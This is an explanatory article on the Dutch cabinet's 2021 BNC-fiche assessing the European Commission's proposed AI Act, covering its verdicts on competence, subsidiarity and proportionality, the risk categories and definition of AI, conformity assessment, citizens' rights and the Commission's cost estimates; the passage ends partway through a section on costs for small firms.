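# The Dutch cabinet's 2021 assessment of the proposed EU AI Act

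## What is a BNC-fiche, and did the cabinet think the EU should regulate AI?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, published its proposal on 21 April 2021. Ministers of the member states and the European Parliament then negotiated the text and adopted an amended version in 2024, as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Every national government needed a position for those negotiations. The Dutch cabinet (the ministers and state secretaries, in 2021 a caretaker government) set out its first position in a document called a BNC-fiche.

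A BNC-fiche is the cabinet's standard written assessment of a new Commission proposal. BNC stands for *Beoordeling Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen* ("assessment of new Commission proposals"), which is also the name of the working group of civil servants that prepares the fiches. The cabinet has informed parliament in this way since 1991, according to *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2011), a letter from the Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken (foreign ministry) to the lower house.

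In *Fiche*, foreign minister Sigrid Kaag (2021) gave the Tweede Kamer the cabinet's assessment of the AI proposal on 31 May 2021, forty days after the Commission published it. The cabinet thought the EU should regulate AI. It judged that the EU had the power to make this law, that the EU was the right level for it, and that the measures went no further than necessary. It also had many questions, some of which are hard to reconcile with its view that the measures went no further than necessary.

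### From Brussels to parliament in six weeks

How far readers can rely on the fiche depends on the procedure used to produce it. KCBR's *Leidraad voor de Werkgroep Beoordeling Nieuwe Commissievoorstellen (BNC)* (2024) is the government's internal manual for the working group. It dates from three years after the AI fiche, but its deadlines match those in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst nieuwe EU-voorstellen 2018, week 42-43 (FIN)* (2018), a staff note from three years before the fiche, so it is probably a fair guide to the procedure in 2021.

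The working group includes all ministries and the associations of municipalities, provinces and water boards. An official at the lead ministry writes a draft. Colleagues elsewhere get at least three working days to comment, the group reviews the text at its weekly meeting, and a higher coordinating committee passes it to the council of ministers for approval. If the committee cannot agree, the ministers have to discuss the text. The foreign ministry then sends the result to both houses of parliament, and the group's secretariat sends it to the Dutch members of the European Parliament.

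Kaag signed the covering letter, but three ministries other than hers shared the lead on the subject: Economic Affairs and Climate, Justice and Security, and the Interior. This combination fits the proposal, which covered products, policing and the government's use of software.

Kaag also sent a companion *Fiche* (2021) that day, number 3128 in the same parliamentary series. It covers the Commission's accompanying policy paper, which sets out plans for investment and research. The Eerste Kamer, the upper house, received both fiches on the same date. Its version of the fiche on the law is Kaag's *Fiche 2* (2021).

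The government and parliament have agreed on a template for these documents, so the questions are the same each time. For a proposed law, the cabinet has to set out:

- what the Commission wants, what Dutch policy already is, and what the Netherlands will aim for in the negotiations;
- where the other member states and the European Parliament seem to stand;
- whether the proposal passes three tests: competence (do the EU treaties give the EU the power to make this law?), subsidiarity (can the EU reach the goal better than the member states can alone?) and proportionality (does the measure suit its goal and go no further than needed?);
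- what it will cost governments, businesses and citizens;
- what follows for Dutch law, for enforcement and for developing countries.

On developing countries the cabinet needed four Dutch words to report that there were no implications.

According to KCBR's manual, the fiche is the first Dutch input for the negotiations between member states. The cabinet may change its mind as the talks go on, and it cannot impose its view, since the member states decide on a law like this by qualified majority and need the agreement of the European Parliament. The fiche still carries weight, because every ministry has had the chance to object to the wording, the ministers have approved it, and parliament can later ask what became of it. In this case, the cabinet reported that the first reactions of other member states were mostly positive and that the European Parliament would probably welcome the plan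 too.

### What the Commission had proposed

The Commission wanted AI systems on the European market to be safe and to respect fundamental rights. It also wanted a single market for these systems, without different rules in each country, and enough legal certainty for companies to invest. The proposal applied to public bodies as well as companies, and covered systems sold or put into service in the EU, wherever they were built. It excluded systems that serve only military purposes.

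The basic idea was to make the duties heavier as the risk rises. Kaag's fiche describes four categories:

| Category | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | manipulating people's behaviour, exploiting the vulnerable, social scoring, live biometric identification by police in public spaces | a ban, with exceptions for the police use |
| High risk | safety components of regulated products; systems used in education, recruitment, asylum or law enforcement | a set of requirements, and a check before sale or use |
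| Transparency risk | chatbots, deepfakes, emotion recognition, sorting people by biometric traits | a duty to tell people what they are dealing with |
| Little or no risk | everything else | voluntary codes of conduct |

Most of the substance is in the high-risk category. A system counted as high-risk if it was, or was part of, a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a machine or a toy, or if it appeared on a separate list of uses that threaten fundamental rights in particular. The cabinet noticed that this list consisted mainly of public-sector uses, with some from finance and employment. The Dutch state would therefore be regulated too, which helps to explain the tone of several later passages.

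The main obligations fell on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, to market it or put it into service. Providers of high-risk systems had to meet requirements on data, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Before a system was sold or used, the provider had to show that it met these requirements in a conformity assessment, and could then attach the CE mark, which also appears on electrical goods. The provider had to repeat the assessment after any substantial change to the system. Users, which the proposal defined as organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, had fewer duties. Importers and distributors also had some duties.

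For most high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product, the Commission chose to have providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves rather than require an outside inspection. Šefčovič and Breton (2022), the Commission's vice-president and the commissioner responsible, later explained this choice to the Eerste Kamer in *Brief van vicevoorzitter Šefčovič van de Europese Commissie en lid Breton*. They argued that thorough self-assessment, with strong enforcement afterwards and substantial penalties, was the realistic choice for systems that had so far faced no checks before sale.

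Enforcement would be mostly national. Each member state would designate a general supervisor for the law and further supervisors for particular sectors, with the power to inspect datasets and documentation and to impose fines. For AI in law enforcement, the supervisor would have to be either the data protection authority or a body that already supervised policing, immigration or asylum. A European board, made up of the heads of the national supervisors and the EU's own data protection supervisor, would sit above them. Providers would have to register their high-risk systems in an EU database.

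### Why the cabinet was inclined to agree

Before the proposal, on 8 October 2019, the cabinet had launched its Strategic Action Plan for Artificial Intelligence, with letters to parliament on AI and human rights and on the risks of data analysis by government. The plan aimed to benefit from AI economically and socially, and to protect public interests while doing so. Kaag's companion fiche repeats both aims. Public funding supported the first aim, and the Commission counted €45 million a year in public investment under the plan and €276 million from the National Growth Fund, a Dutch investment fund.

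The Commission's February 2020 White Paper on AI described an "ecosystem of excellence" (research, investment, skills) and an "ecosystem of trust" (rules). The cabinet replied that the two had to go together, and that trust would create the conditions for people to use AI. The 2021 proposal was the Commission's attempt to build the ecosystem of trust, so rejecting it outright would have contradicted a position the cabinet had taken barely a year earlier.

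The cabinet noted that existing law already applied to AI, since it mostly regulates conduct and consequences rather than technology. Discrimination is illegal whether or not an algorithm is involved, government decisions have to meet legal standards however officials reach them, and product liability applies when a product causes damage. But experience with AI, and with how well the existing rules applied to it, had convinced the cabinet that new rules and instruments were necessary. It also liked the idea that the EU might set the standard for the rest of the world. In the companion fiche, it mentioned that ambition alongside the billions that the United States and China were investing.

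The cabinet's one distinctive condition was a "learning approach", in which research, experiments and pilots should show whether a rule is useful, necessary and workable, and lawmakers should adjust it accordingly. This fits a little awkwardly with a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly and identically in every member state and takes years to amend. The cabinet therefore asked the Commission to clarify what it could now and to leave enough room to evaluate and correct what it could not.

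### Three times yes

The cabinet gave a positive verdict on all three tests.

The proposal cited two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) as the basis for the EU's competence to regulate AI. Article 114 allows the EU to harmonise national laws so that the internal market works. Article 16 allows it to make rules on the protection of personal data. The cabinet accepted Article 114 because the law would support a market in safe and reliable AI. It accepted Article 16 because parts of the law concerned systems that process personal data, especially for biometric identification.

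The ban on social scoring rests on a power over the internal market because national rules might otherwise diverge. In the explanatory memorandum to the Europese Commissie's *Wet op de artificiële intelligentie* (2021), the Dutch text of the proposal, the Commission reported that some member states were already considering their own laws to keep AI safe and respectful of fundamental rights. Companies would then face different requirements in each country and would not know which applied to them. The cabinet did not discuss this risk when it assessed competence, but it used much the same argument for subsidiarity.

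The cabinet gave three reasons for regulating AI at EU level. AI systems can create risks to safety and fundamental rights across borders. Companies in the market need a level playing field. If each member state added its own legal framework, the market would fragment, which the cabinet thought especially unwelcome because developers, data and analysis are often in different countries.

The case for EU-level rules is convincing for a medical device or a recruitment program sold in twenty-seven countries. It is less obvious for a system that a Dutch municipality or police force builds only for its own use, and the high-risk list could cover many such systems. A supporter of the proposal could reply that public bodies buy much of their software and data on the same international market, and that a citizen's rights should not depend on the country in which an algorithm runs. The cabinet made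 neither point. It assessed subsidiarity for the law as a whole, although elsewhere in the fiche it wondered whether conformity assessments would work for systems that an organisation develops for itself. Others did distinguish between the public and private sectors. In the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021), a written exchange with the cabinet, members of three left-wing parties asked whether some member states wanted to move the police provisions into a separate proposal.

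The cabinet found the form and content of the proposal proportionate to its goal. It considered duties that rise with the risk a suitable way to protect safety and fundamental rights. It also found that the proposal went no further than necessary and left member states enough room, for example in how they organised supervision and enforcement.

### Proportionate, but to what?

This third verdict is weak because judging that a law goes no further than necessary requires at least a rough idea of how far it goes, and the cabinet said repeatedly that it did not have one. It found the definition of AI so broad that it could cover every algorithmic information system. It wrote that it was not yet clear enough which AI systems the proposal covered, and that the costs to government could therefore be considerable. It also stated twice, in nearly the same words, that it could not yet say conclusively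 what the implications would be.

The cabinet's reasons do not fill the gap. Scaling duties to risk is a good argument that the method suits the goal, but it leaves open whether the European Commission had defined "high risk" correctly. The freedom to organise supervision nationally matters to ministries and inspectorates, but it does not reduce the burden on the organisations they inspect, which have to produce the same documentation whichever authority reads it. The Commission had at least addressed the burden directly, arguing that the costs to businesses were in proportion to the goals and to the benefits businesses could expect. The cabinet did not repeat that argument in its verdict, and would have struggled to, because it suspected that the Commission's cost estimates were too low.

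The cabinet's positive verdict was conditional. In the same paragraph, it asked for clarifications about the bans, the high-risk categories and the fit with existing law, such as the impact assessments that organisations already carry out under EU privacy rules. The most sympathetic reading is that the cabinet approved of the design and trusted the negotiations to settle the details. That is reasonable for an opening position, since a negative verdict would have suggested that the cabinet opposed the law, which it did not.

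Still, the cabinet could have reserved final judgement on the law as a whole. It did so for the transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes, a much smaller part of the proposal, writing that the Commission would have to work them out further first.

The cabinet came close to conceding the problem half a year later. When members of the liberal VVD asked in the exchange with the Eerste Kamer whether the definitions were not very broad, four members of the cabinet answered on 14 December 2021 that they shared the concern. They said the broad definition of an AI system, the long list of techniques and the broad risk areas could together lead to overregulation of systems with minimal risk, and so to a disproportionate (*onevenredig*) burden on organisations. The fiche had called the proposal proportionate (*evenredig*) to its goal. This was not a formal reversal, because better drafting might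 remove the danger and they were working on a tighter definition. But it is difficult to hold both views without treating the May verdict as provisional.

### Did parliament object?

The Dutch parliament could also have objected to the EU regulating AI. Under a protocol to the EU treaties, national parliaments have eight weeks after receiving a proposal to send a "reasoned opinion", a formal statement that it breaches the principle of subsidiarity. Each parliament has two votes, one per chamber if it has two chambers. If the objections reach a third of all votes (a quarter for proposals on police and criminal justice cooperation), the Commission must review its proposal, though it may keep it if it explains why. With twenty-seven member states, a third is 18 of 54 votes, so the Dutch chambers could together have supplied two of the 18 votes needed.

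Neither of them appears to have tried. The evidence for this is indirect, but it all points the same way. The cabinet normally has six weeks to produce a fiche. If a chamber has announced in advance that it wants to check a proposal for subsidiarity, the term drops to three weeks, so that members know the cabinet's view while they can still act on it. The AI fiche took forty days. That fits the ordinary six-week term and suggests that neither chamber had put the proposal on its list for a check. Counting from 21 April, the eight weeks would have ended on 16 June, barely two weeks after the fiche arrived. (The period officially starts only when the proposal exists in all EU languages, so the true deadline may have been later.)

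When the chambers did take up the subject, they did not ask whether the EU should act. The Tweede Kamer (2021) sent the cabinet written questions on 10 September and received answers on 15 October. The VVD members began by endorsing the cabinet's own questions for the Commission.

The Eerste Kamer went further and wrote to Brussels directly. Its *Brief van de voorzitter van de vaste commissie voor Justitie en Veiligheid* (2021) went out on 5 November, more than six months after the proposal. The letter was critical, but it was not a subsidiarity objection, which is a claim that the EU should leave a matter to the member states. Members of GroenLinks (the Greens), joined by the Labour party and the Socialists, began by supporting the need for an EU regulation. They then asked why the ban on social scoring did not extend to private companies, why the ban on biometric surveillance covered only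 "real-time" identification, and why the text hardly mentioned the people assessed by AI systems. Nearly everything they asked for would have made the regulation stricter.

The Commission treated the letter as part of the "political dialogue", its name for ordinary correspondence with national parliaments. Šefčovič and Breton replied on 5 February 2022, exactly three months later. They explained each choice and said they hoped the dialogue would continue. The English version of the reply thanked the Eerste Kamer for its "Opinion" (European Commission, 2022), which is easily confused with the reasoned opinion of the treaty protocol. The letter was not a reasoned opinion, so it counted towards no threshold and did not oblige the Commission to review anything. On social scoring by companies, the two commissioners said only that the European Parliament and the member states were free to widen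 the ban.

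## What did the cabinet think of the risk-based approach?

The cabinet supported stricter rules for riskier AI systems, but it objected to much of the wording that would put this into practice. Its reasons for wanting stricter rules are clearest in the part of Kaag's fiche that compares the proposal with the Dutch constitution. Some AI systems are opaque, complex, dependent on data and able to act autonomously, and the cabinet thought these properties could endanger almost every fundamental right. For example, a biased system can discriminate, which may also affect someone's social security or education. If nobody can follow how a system works, a citizen who challenges its output in court starts at a disadvantage.

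The cabinet expected the requirements for high-risk systems, which included advance testing and risk management, to prevent bias and wrongly applied decisions in education, employment, public services, policing and the courts. In its October 2021 answers to the Tweede Kamer, it added that Dutch law already requires public bodies to give reasons for their decisions. The new requirements would reinforce this, because officials would have to be able to understand the high-risk systems they use.

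### A definition that could cover almost any algorithm

Article 3 of the proposal set two conditions for calling software an AI system. It had to be developed with at least one technique listed in Annex I. It also had to generate outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings, in pursuit of objectives set by people.

The second condition excludes very little, since almost any office program that supports decisions produces a prediction or a recommendation. The long list of techniques therefore had to separate AI from other software. Besides machine learning, in which a system derives its rules from data, the list included classical statistics, decision trees and search methods. A decision tree can be as simple as a few yes-or-no questions about income and household size.

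The European Commission called its definition of AI future-proof. The cabinet objected that it could cover all algorithmic information systems, including many already in use that nobody regards as AI. Part of its objection was that the definition matched neither scientific nor everyday usage. It also differed from the definition by the Commission's own expert group, which the Commission had used until then. The cabinet did understand why the Commission wanted to cover more than systems that learn or reason for themselves.

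The cabinet also feared that such a broad definition could make the administrative burden very large. But the fiche does not mention that the definition alone does not trigger the heavy duties. In October, replying to questions from members of the VVD about the scope, the cabinet explained that a system must also be high-risk, either through the product safety laws in Annex II or through the list of uses in Annex III. A route planner built with search methods, for example, might count as AI without ever needing a conformity assessment.

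The broad definition of AI adds little burden outside the listed areas, but it could add a lot within them because hardly any software would be too simple to fall under it.

The October answers were also more sympathetic to the Commission's reasoning. The cabinet now wrote that science has no fixed definition of AI, and that the possible risk to people should count rather than how sophisticated the algorithm is. This is a good argument, because a crude scoring rule can wrongly deny someone a benefit just as a neural network can, and a law about harm does not need to follow computer scientists' vocabulary. The only complaint that remains is the practical one about simple and fairly harmless systems that happen to be used in a listed area.

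The cabinet said it understood the approach and was still considering a tighter definition of AI. Members of the Christian Democratic CDA asked whether the definition could focus on machine learning and on complex algorithms whose decisions are hard to trace. The pro-European party Volt asked which definition the cabinet wanted. The cabinet referred both parties to the answers it had given the VVD, which contain no alternative definition.

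The cabinet was less accommodating in Brussels, so its softer tone towards parliament was not a change of position. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a table of written comments from seventeen member states, includes Dutch remarks for a deadline of 26 October, eleven days after the answers to parliament. The Netherlands wrote that it "worries about" the definition, which might create an "overbroad scope". It wanted to limit the law to systems whose specific characteristics justify the extra measures, but did not name those characteristics. Ireland raised a similar concern in a companion table, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), that the definition could capture ordinary automation.

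### Which uses count as high-risk?

In the fiche, the cabinet said the wording of the high-risk categories needed clarification. By October it could broadly accept the categories. Several members of parliament worried that they were too narrow. Volt called the definition of high risk restrictive, and GroenLinks asked what would happen to a dangerous application in a sector not on the list.

The cabinet replied that the Commission seemed to look at the area in which an organisation uses a system, rather than at the sector or the system itself. That hardly answers the question, since the requirements would still not apply to a dangerous use outside the areas listed in Annex III. The Commission could not easily fix this later, because it could add systems only within the eight areas already listed. Adding a ninth area would require amending the law.

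The Netherlands proposed one clarification that would protect more people. Annex III covered systems that assess "students", which could mean only those in vocational and higher education. In its comments to the Council of the EU, the Netherlands suggested covering "pupils and students" at all levels, because schools use AI too and younger children are more vulnerable.

### When is a public body a provider?

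The proposal placed most duties on providers, so the Dutch state had a strong interest in whether it would count as one. The cabinet wrote in the fiche that it was unclear whether organisations that develop systems for their own use, particularly government bodies, would be providers. It also asked for clarity about *ingebruikname* (putting into service).

The text of the proposal already partly resolved the question. Its definition of a provider included public authorities, and its definition of putting a system into service included supplying it "for own use on the Union market". The doubt was understandable, because a ministry that writes software for its own staff is not obviously doing anything on a market. But when the CDA asked what definition the cabinet would accept, the cabinet answered in October that it could agree with the proposal's definition.

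By then the Commission had confirmed that a government organisation can be a provider. If it develops a high-risk system for its own use, it is both provider and user, and has to carry out the conformity assessment or have someone else do it. The cabinet gave parliament two reasons for including in-house systems. The first was that an exemption would encourage organisations to build their own software to avoid the rules. The second was that in-house development also affects the market, because it takes work away from companies that could have supplied the system. The first reason is stronger, since the person a system assesses runs the same risk whoever built it.

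The cabinet wrote that when companies and public bodies develop a system together, it is hard to say who has which role and therefore which responsibilities. In its October comments, the Netherlands asked for more clarity about organisations with several roles. At the end of November, the Council of the EU (2021) reworked the definitions of provider and user in a revised text.

### An example: a municipality and its benefits system

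Suppose a Dutch municipality builds software to help decide on benefit applications. The software uses a decision tree, built from old case files, to recommend that an official approve an application, refuse it or look into it further.

1. The software is an AI system. It uses a technique on the list in Annex I, and it generates recommendations that influence what officials do.
2. It is also a high-risk system. It has nothing to do with the products in Annex II, but Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for benefits.
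3. The municipality is the provider, because it developed the system to put it into service for its own use. It is also the user.
4. As provider, it has to identify the risks, including those of foreseeable misuse, and reduce them. It has to examine its case files for bias and gaps, write technical documentation, and make sure that officials can understand and oversee the system.
5. Before officials start using the software, the municipality assesses whether it meets the requirements. It then draws up a declaration of conformity, attaches a CE mark to its own benefits software and registers the system in the EU database.
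6. As user, it has to follow the instructions for use, which it has written itself. Its existing obligations under privacy law and administrative law continue to apply.
7. If it later makes a substantial change to the system, it has to repeat the assessment.

A municipality that already had such a system when the law began to apply would face these duties only if it significantly changed the system's design or purpose.

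### Could organisations check themselves?

Conformity assessment comes from product safety law, where a manufacturer checks a finished product before selling it. The cabinet doubted whether this would work for every system an organisation puts into service internally. It wanted to know exactly what the assessments would mean for certain government services, so that it could weigh them against an alternative, which it did not specify.

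The cabinet also asked for a critical look at the duties concerning training data, and at how to judge whether providers had met them. It did not explain why, but the reason was probably the wording of Article 10, which required datasets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". No municipality could promise that about years of case files. If officials had wrongly refused certain applicants in the past, the files would record those refusals as ordinary outcomes, and the software would learn from them. Requiring perfect data would either rule out most systems or encourage providers to claim that their data was perfect.

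Providers would have to repeat the assessment after a "substantial" change, and the cabinet also wanted the Commission to explain when a change is substantial and whether the provider then has to go through all the steps again. When the VVD asked the same thing, the cabinet replied that it was impossible to give a list or a definition, and that according to the Commission the answer depended on the system's intended purpose.

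This is odd, because the proposal did define a substantial change as one that affected the system's compliance with the requirements or altered the purpose for which the provider had assessed it. Under this definition, a municipality that starts using its benefits software to look for fraud has made a substantial change, because the purpose is different. Rebuilding the decision tree with a new year of files is harder to classify, because the purpose stays the same but the accuracy may change.

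Members of parliament had concerns about letting providers assess the quality of their own AI systems. The Socialist Party (SP) considered this wholly inadequate for such risky systems. GroenLinks asked who would independently check the self-assessments. Volt feared that the burden and complexity would make the assessments worse, so that unreliable systems could pass.

The cabinet pointed out that independent bodies would still assess many products under existing safety laws. It said that for the other high-risk systems, supervisors would check compliance afterwards and providers would have to register. It thought this could produce good results, but was still examining whether the proposal had enough safeguards against inadequate assessments. It also noted that existing product rules use both internal and independent external checks, but did not promise to press for more external ones.

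Registration helps a supervisor learn that a system exists, but it reveals little about the quality of the assessment. The supervisor's other powers matter more. It could inspect documents and datasets, and test a system if the documents did not show whether the provider had breached rules on fundamental rights. How often it would test systems depends on staff, and the cabinet doubted that the Commission had allowed for enough.

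In its comments to the Council, the Netherlands also asked for tools, roadmaps and checklists to help small organisations with the assessment. These would partly address Volt's concern that some providers lack the expertise to do it well, but not the SP's concern that providers have an interest in a favourable result.

GroenLinks asked whether users should also have to carry out a conformity assessment, since people can misuse a well-designed system. The cabinet thought the existing provisions covered this. Providers would have to warn users about foreseeable misuse, users would have to follow the instructions, and obligations such as the impact assessment under privacy law would still apply.

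### Is it enough to tell people?

The main requirement for systems in the transparency category, such as chatbots and deepfakes, was disclosure. The cabinet liked this in principle because such systems can violate human rights or cause other harm. But it found the proposal unclear about whether the developer, the platform showing the notice, or both had to inform the public. It added that disclosure works only if people cannot easily get around it.

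Article 52 required providers to design chatbots so that people would know they were dealing with an AI system, and required users to disclose deepfakes, emotion recognition and biometric sorting. But the cabinet's worry about evasion was justified. The definition of a user excluded anyone acting in a personal, non-professional capacity, so these people had no duty to label deepfakes they made. A platform that only displayed a deepfake had no duty to label it either, because it was neither a provider nor a user.

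The cabinet also asked whether disclosure was enough to prevent harm, and whether other laws already forbade some of these practices, such as processing biometric data without consent. Labelling a deepfake may stop voters from believing a fake speech, but it does little for a woman who appears in a fake pornographic video. When the VVD asked whether deepfake technology belonged on the high-risk list, the cabinet answered that labels could help citizens judge information. But it acknowledged the problem of pornographic deepfakes and had commissioned Tilburg University to study whether existing law was adequate. It would decide after the study whether to ask for more in the negotiations.

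The proposal treated emotion recognition systems as high-risk in policing, asylum, migration and border control, and required only disclosure elsewhere. The cabinet noted that some of these systems intrude deeply on privacy without processing biometric or other specially protected data, so the stricter privacy rules do not apply to them. It was therefore considering further requirements and planned a round-table discussion.

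### No new rights for citizens

The proposal regulated the organisations that make and use AI but gave no new rights to the people subject to AI-assisted decisions. The cabinet noticed this in May and accepted it because, in its view, the regulation was not meant to create such rights. It stressed that they should still come in more specific laws, for example on consumer protection, and that people should know how to obtain redress, including across borders.

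Many members of parliament were not satisfied. The CDA passed on a list from consumer organisations of rights missing from the proposal: the rights to transparency, to an explanation, to challenge an algorithmic decision and to complain about a suspected breach. GroenLinks asked the cabinet to press for clear rights of this kind. The social-liberal D66 thought the proposal offered too little insight into AI systems for anyone to check whether their decisions were lawful.

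The cabinet replied that other laws govern the relationship between organisations and citizens, mainly consumer law, administrative law and data protection law, and that people could use these to go to a supervisory authority or a court. Companies may not mislead consumers, whatever technology they use. EU rules due to take effect in May 2022 would require online marketplaces to explain how they rank their offers, and the EU was considering changes to product liability. Under government guidelines, public bodies should also not use algorithms whose outcomes nobody can trace and check.

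In May the cabinet had wanted specific laws to provide the missing rights, but in October it mostly described protection that already existed or was on its way. Neither position did much about the disadvantage in court that the cabinet had identified in the fiche. In the example, an applicant who is refused a benefit by the municipality can object to the decision and ask for reasons. But the proposal gave the applicant no right to see the technical documentation, which is meant for the supervisor, or the instructions, which are meant for the officials. It also gave the applicant no right to be told that software had played a part.

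The cabinet seems to have been less sure of its answer than it appeared. In comments due eleven days later, the Netherlands told the Council that it was still investigating whether the proposal and other laws together gave people affected by AI systems enough legal protection. It also asked that the AI Act leave intact national rules for the setting in which an organisation uses AI, such as public bodies' duty to give reasons. Slovakia gave a possible reason for this in the same table, arguing that because the proposal fully harmonised the rules, any use of AI it did not forbid or restrict would automatically count as lawful and proportionate. The Commission had written that EU privacy law would still apply in full. The Netherlands wanted the same certainty for its administrative law, on which the refused applicant would mainly have to rely.

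## What did the cabinet expect the law to cost?

The cabinet expected the law to cost more than the Commission had estimated, but it did not say how much more. All the sums in Kaag's fiche come from the Commission, and the cabinet added only its doubts about them.

| Cost | The Commission's estimate | The cabinet's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a high-risk system | about €10,000 per system, against average development costs of €170,000 | probably too low |
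| Using a high-risk system | €5,000 to €8,000 a year | probably too low |
| Compliance across the EU | €100 million to €500 million in 2025 | no separate judgement |
| National supervision | 1 to 25 full-time equivalents (FTE) per member state | too optimistic |
| EU budget, 2023–2027 | €2.2 million for operations and administration, €7.7 million for staff | has to fit within the agreed EU budget |

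### Where the €10,000 comes from

The Commission based its figures on research it had commissioned. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, imagined an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks that five groups of requirements would create, estimated the time for each task with standard tables from the German statistical office, and multiplied the hours by a wage of €32. Then they added extra staff and services from outside. The results per system were:

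- training data: €2,763
- documents and record-keeping: €4,390
- provision of information: €3,627
- human oversight: €7,764
- robustness and accuracy: €10,733

Together these come to €29,277, or 17% of the development cost. The Commission arrived at about €10,000 by counting only training data, documents and information, which add up to €10,780. It left out robustness and accuracy because it assumed that a competent company would already test whether its product works. It counted human oversight as a cost to the user, which explains the €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

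The fiche put the extra one-off cost at €10,000 on a development cost of €170,000 and called this roughly 4 to 5%, but it is 5.9%. The percentage came from the Commission's impact assessment, which had reduced the €10,000 by about a third, to between €6,000 and €7,000 in 2025, because companies would do some of the work without a law and would get better at the rest. The impact assessment gave the reduced amount as 4 to 5% of the development cost, although it is 3.5 to 4.1%. The cabinet applied that percentage to the original €10,000.

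The discount is fairly speculative. Renda and colleagues ranked economic sectors by how intensively they use data, then assumed that the best-prepared sector would save half the cost and that the others would partly or wholly catch up by 2025. The same method gave a saving of only about 10% in 2022, when they expected the law to take effect.

The hourly wage of €32 is another weak point, since most experts at a workshop the researchers organised said it was too low for AI specialists. The €10,780 covers about 237 hours of work and a twentieth of a full-time employee. If the wage were doubled to €64, the hours alone would cost about €15,000.

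Members of the VVD asked what the €10,000 was based on, and whether it depended on the type of system or the type of company. In its October answers to the Tweede Kamer, the cabinet referred to the impact assessment and listed all five groups of requirements, including the two that the €10,000 does not cover. It did not answer the second question, but the estimate depends on neither, because the researchers calculated the cost of one average system at one average firm.

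### One system over five years

Most of the discussion was about the one-off cost, but using a system for several years costs more. Take an organisation that builds a high-risk system and uses it for five years, like the municipality with its benefits software. On the Commission's figures it would pay:

- €10,000 for compliance during development
- €25,000 to €40,000 for five years of human oversight
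- €35,000 to €50,000 in total, which is 21 to 29% of the average development cost

A company that sells the same system to ten municipalities still pays the €10,000 only once, while the municipalities together pay €250,000 to €400,000 over the five years. Some would pay less, because the Commission expected these costs only where the use of the system calls for human oversight.

It is also unclear whether the €10,000 is a one-off cost. Renda and colleagues called their total an annual compliance cost, but the Commission treated the provider's share as a single payment. If the provider had to pay it every year, the municipality's five-year total would rise to between €75,000 and €90,000. The Commission's reading seems more plausible for work such as checking a dataset, though somebody has to keep the documentation up to date.

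### From one system to the whole EU

The Commission based its estimate of the cost for the EU on investment in AI, which it expected to reach at most €65 billion in 2025. If every system had to meet the requirements, compliance would cost 4 to 5% of that investment, or about €3 billion. The Commission assumed that 5 to 15% of systems would be high-risk, which gives €150 million to €450 million, and it presented this as €100 million to €500 million.

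The share of systems that would count as high-risk is close to a guess. The Commission acknowledged that it could not estimate the costs precisely until lawmakers had settled the list of high-risk systems. If the share were 30%, the same calculation would give €900 million. The cabinet's complaint about the unclear scope therefore also applies to the estimated total. That total excludes what users pay for human oversight, which was the larger part of the cost in the five-year example. The cabinet mentioned a different omission, the cost of voluntary codes of conduct.

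The Commission did not expect companies to move production of high-risk systems out of the EU, since foreign providers would have to meet the same requirements to sell there. It conceded that some systems might become unprofitable, such as recruitment software that makes money only if the provider does not have to prevent it from discriminating against women. The Commission thought the fundamental right should take priority over the lost business in such a case. The cabinet asked the Commission to report later on the actual effects on competitiveness.

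### What did the estimates leave out?

The cabinet pointed out that the figures did not include the cost of audits or of delays while an organisation waits for a conformity assessment or outside verification. Renda and colleagues agreed that delay was a major cost but did not estimate it. They also left out fees for outside lawyers and consultants.

A table in the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* gives €3,000 to €7,500 per system for verifying compliance, and €1,000 to €2,000 a day for auditing a provider's quality management system. The file also contains a negative opinion on the impact assessment from the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality check. The board gave a revised version a positive opinion in March 2021, a month before the Commission published the proposal.

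The largest missing item is the quality management system, the documented procedures an organisation uses to control how it develops and checks its products. The cabinet listed setting one up among developers' duties but gave no cost for it. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with 100 employees and no such system would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and have one product assessed, and then €71,400 a year. These estimates came mainly from interviews with one expert on health software at Philips, though six of eleven respondents at the workshop considered them the most realistic.

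Part of that money is for outside audits and reviews, which most providers of systems on the Annex III list would not need because they could do the assessment themselves. Without the audits and reviews, the one-off cost is still about €125,000 to €225,000.

This item caused a public dispute. ITIF (2021), an American technology think tank, warned in July 2021 that the law would impose significant costs on European businesses and consumers. Its Center for Data Innovation estimated that a small business would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product that requires a quality management system. That matches the top of Renda and colleagues' range for the first year (€330,050 plus €71,400).

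CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank that had led the Commission's study, replied that the estimate for small firms was too high. It also objected that the critics had treated whole sectors as high-risk. In education, for example, the proposal's high-risk category covered only systems that assess students or determine who is admitted. CEPS was defending its own work, but it was right about the text of the proposal.

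In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Ben Mueller, who wrote the critical report, defended counting the cost of the quality management system. Commission staff answered that this would be "misleading", because most companies that make AI systems already have one. In *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act*, Haataja and Bryson (2021) noted that the Commission had deliberately left some of the study's cost categories out of its impact assessment, so the two have to be read as separate sources. They thought the critics had missed this.

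The two sides were mostly describing different companies. A manufacturer of medical devices probably already has a quality management system and only needs to extend it. A municipality, or a start-up that has never sold a regulated product, may well have to build one. €400,000 is a poor guide to the typical cost, but these newcomers would probably pay more than €10,000. Neither side could test its estimate against measured costs, because nobody had yet had to comply with the law.

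### Would small firms pay more?

The cabinet expected small and medium-sized firms, start-ups and small organisations to face higher costs than estimated, and feared that this could keep innovative systems off the market. It gave few reasons, other than that the estimates left out the costs of delay and that the assessment would have to be repeated after a substantial change.

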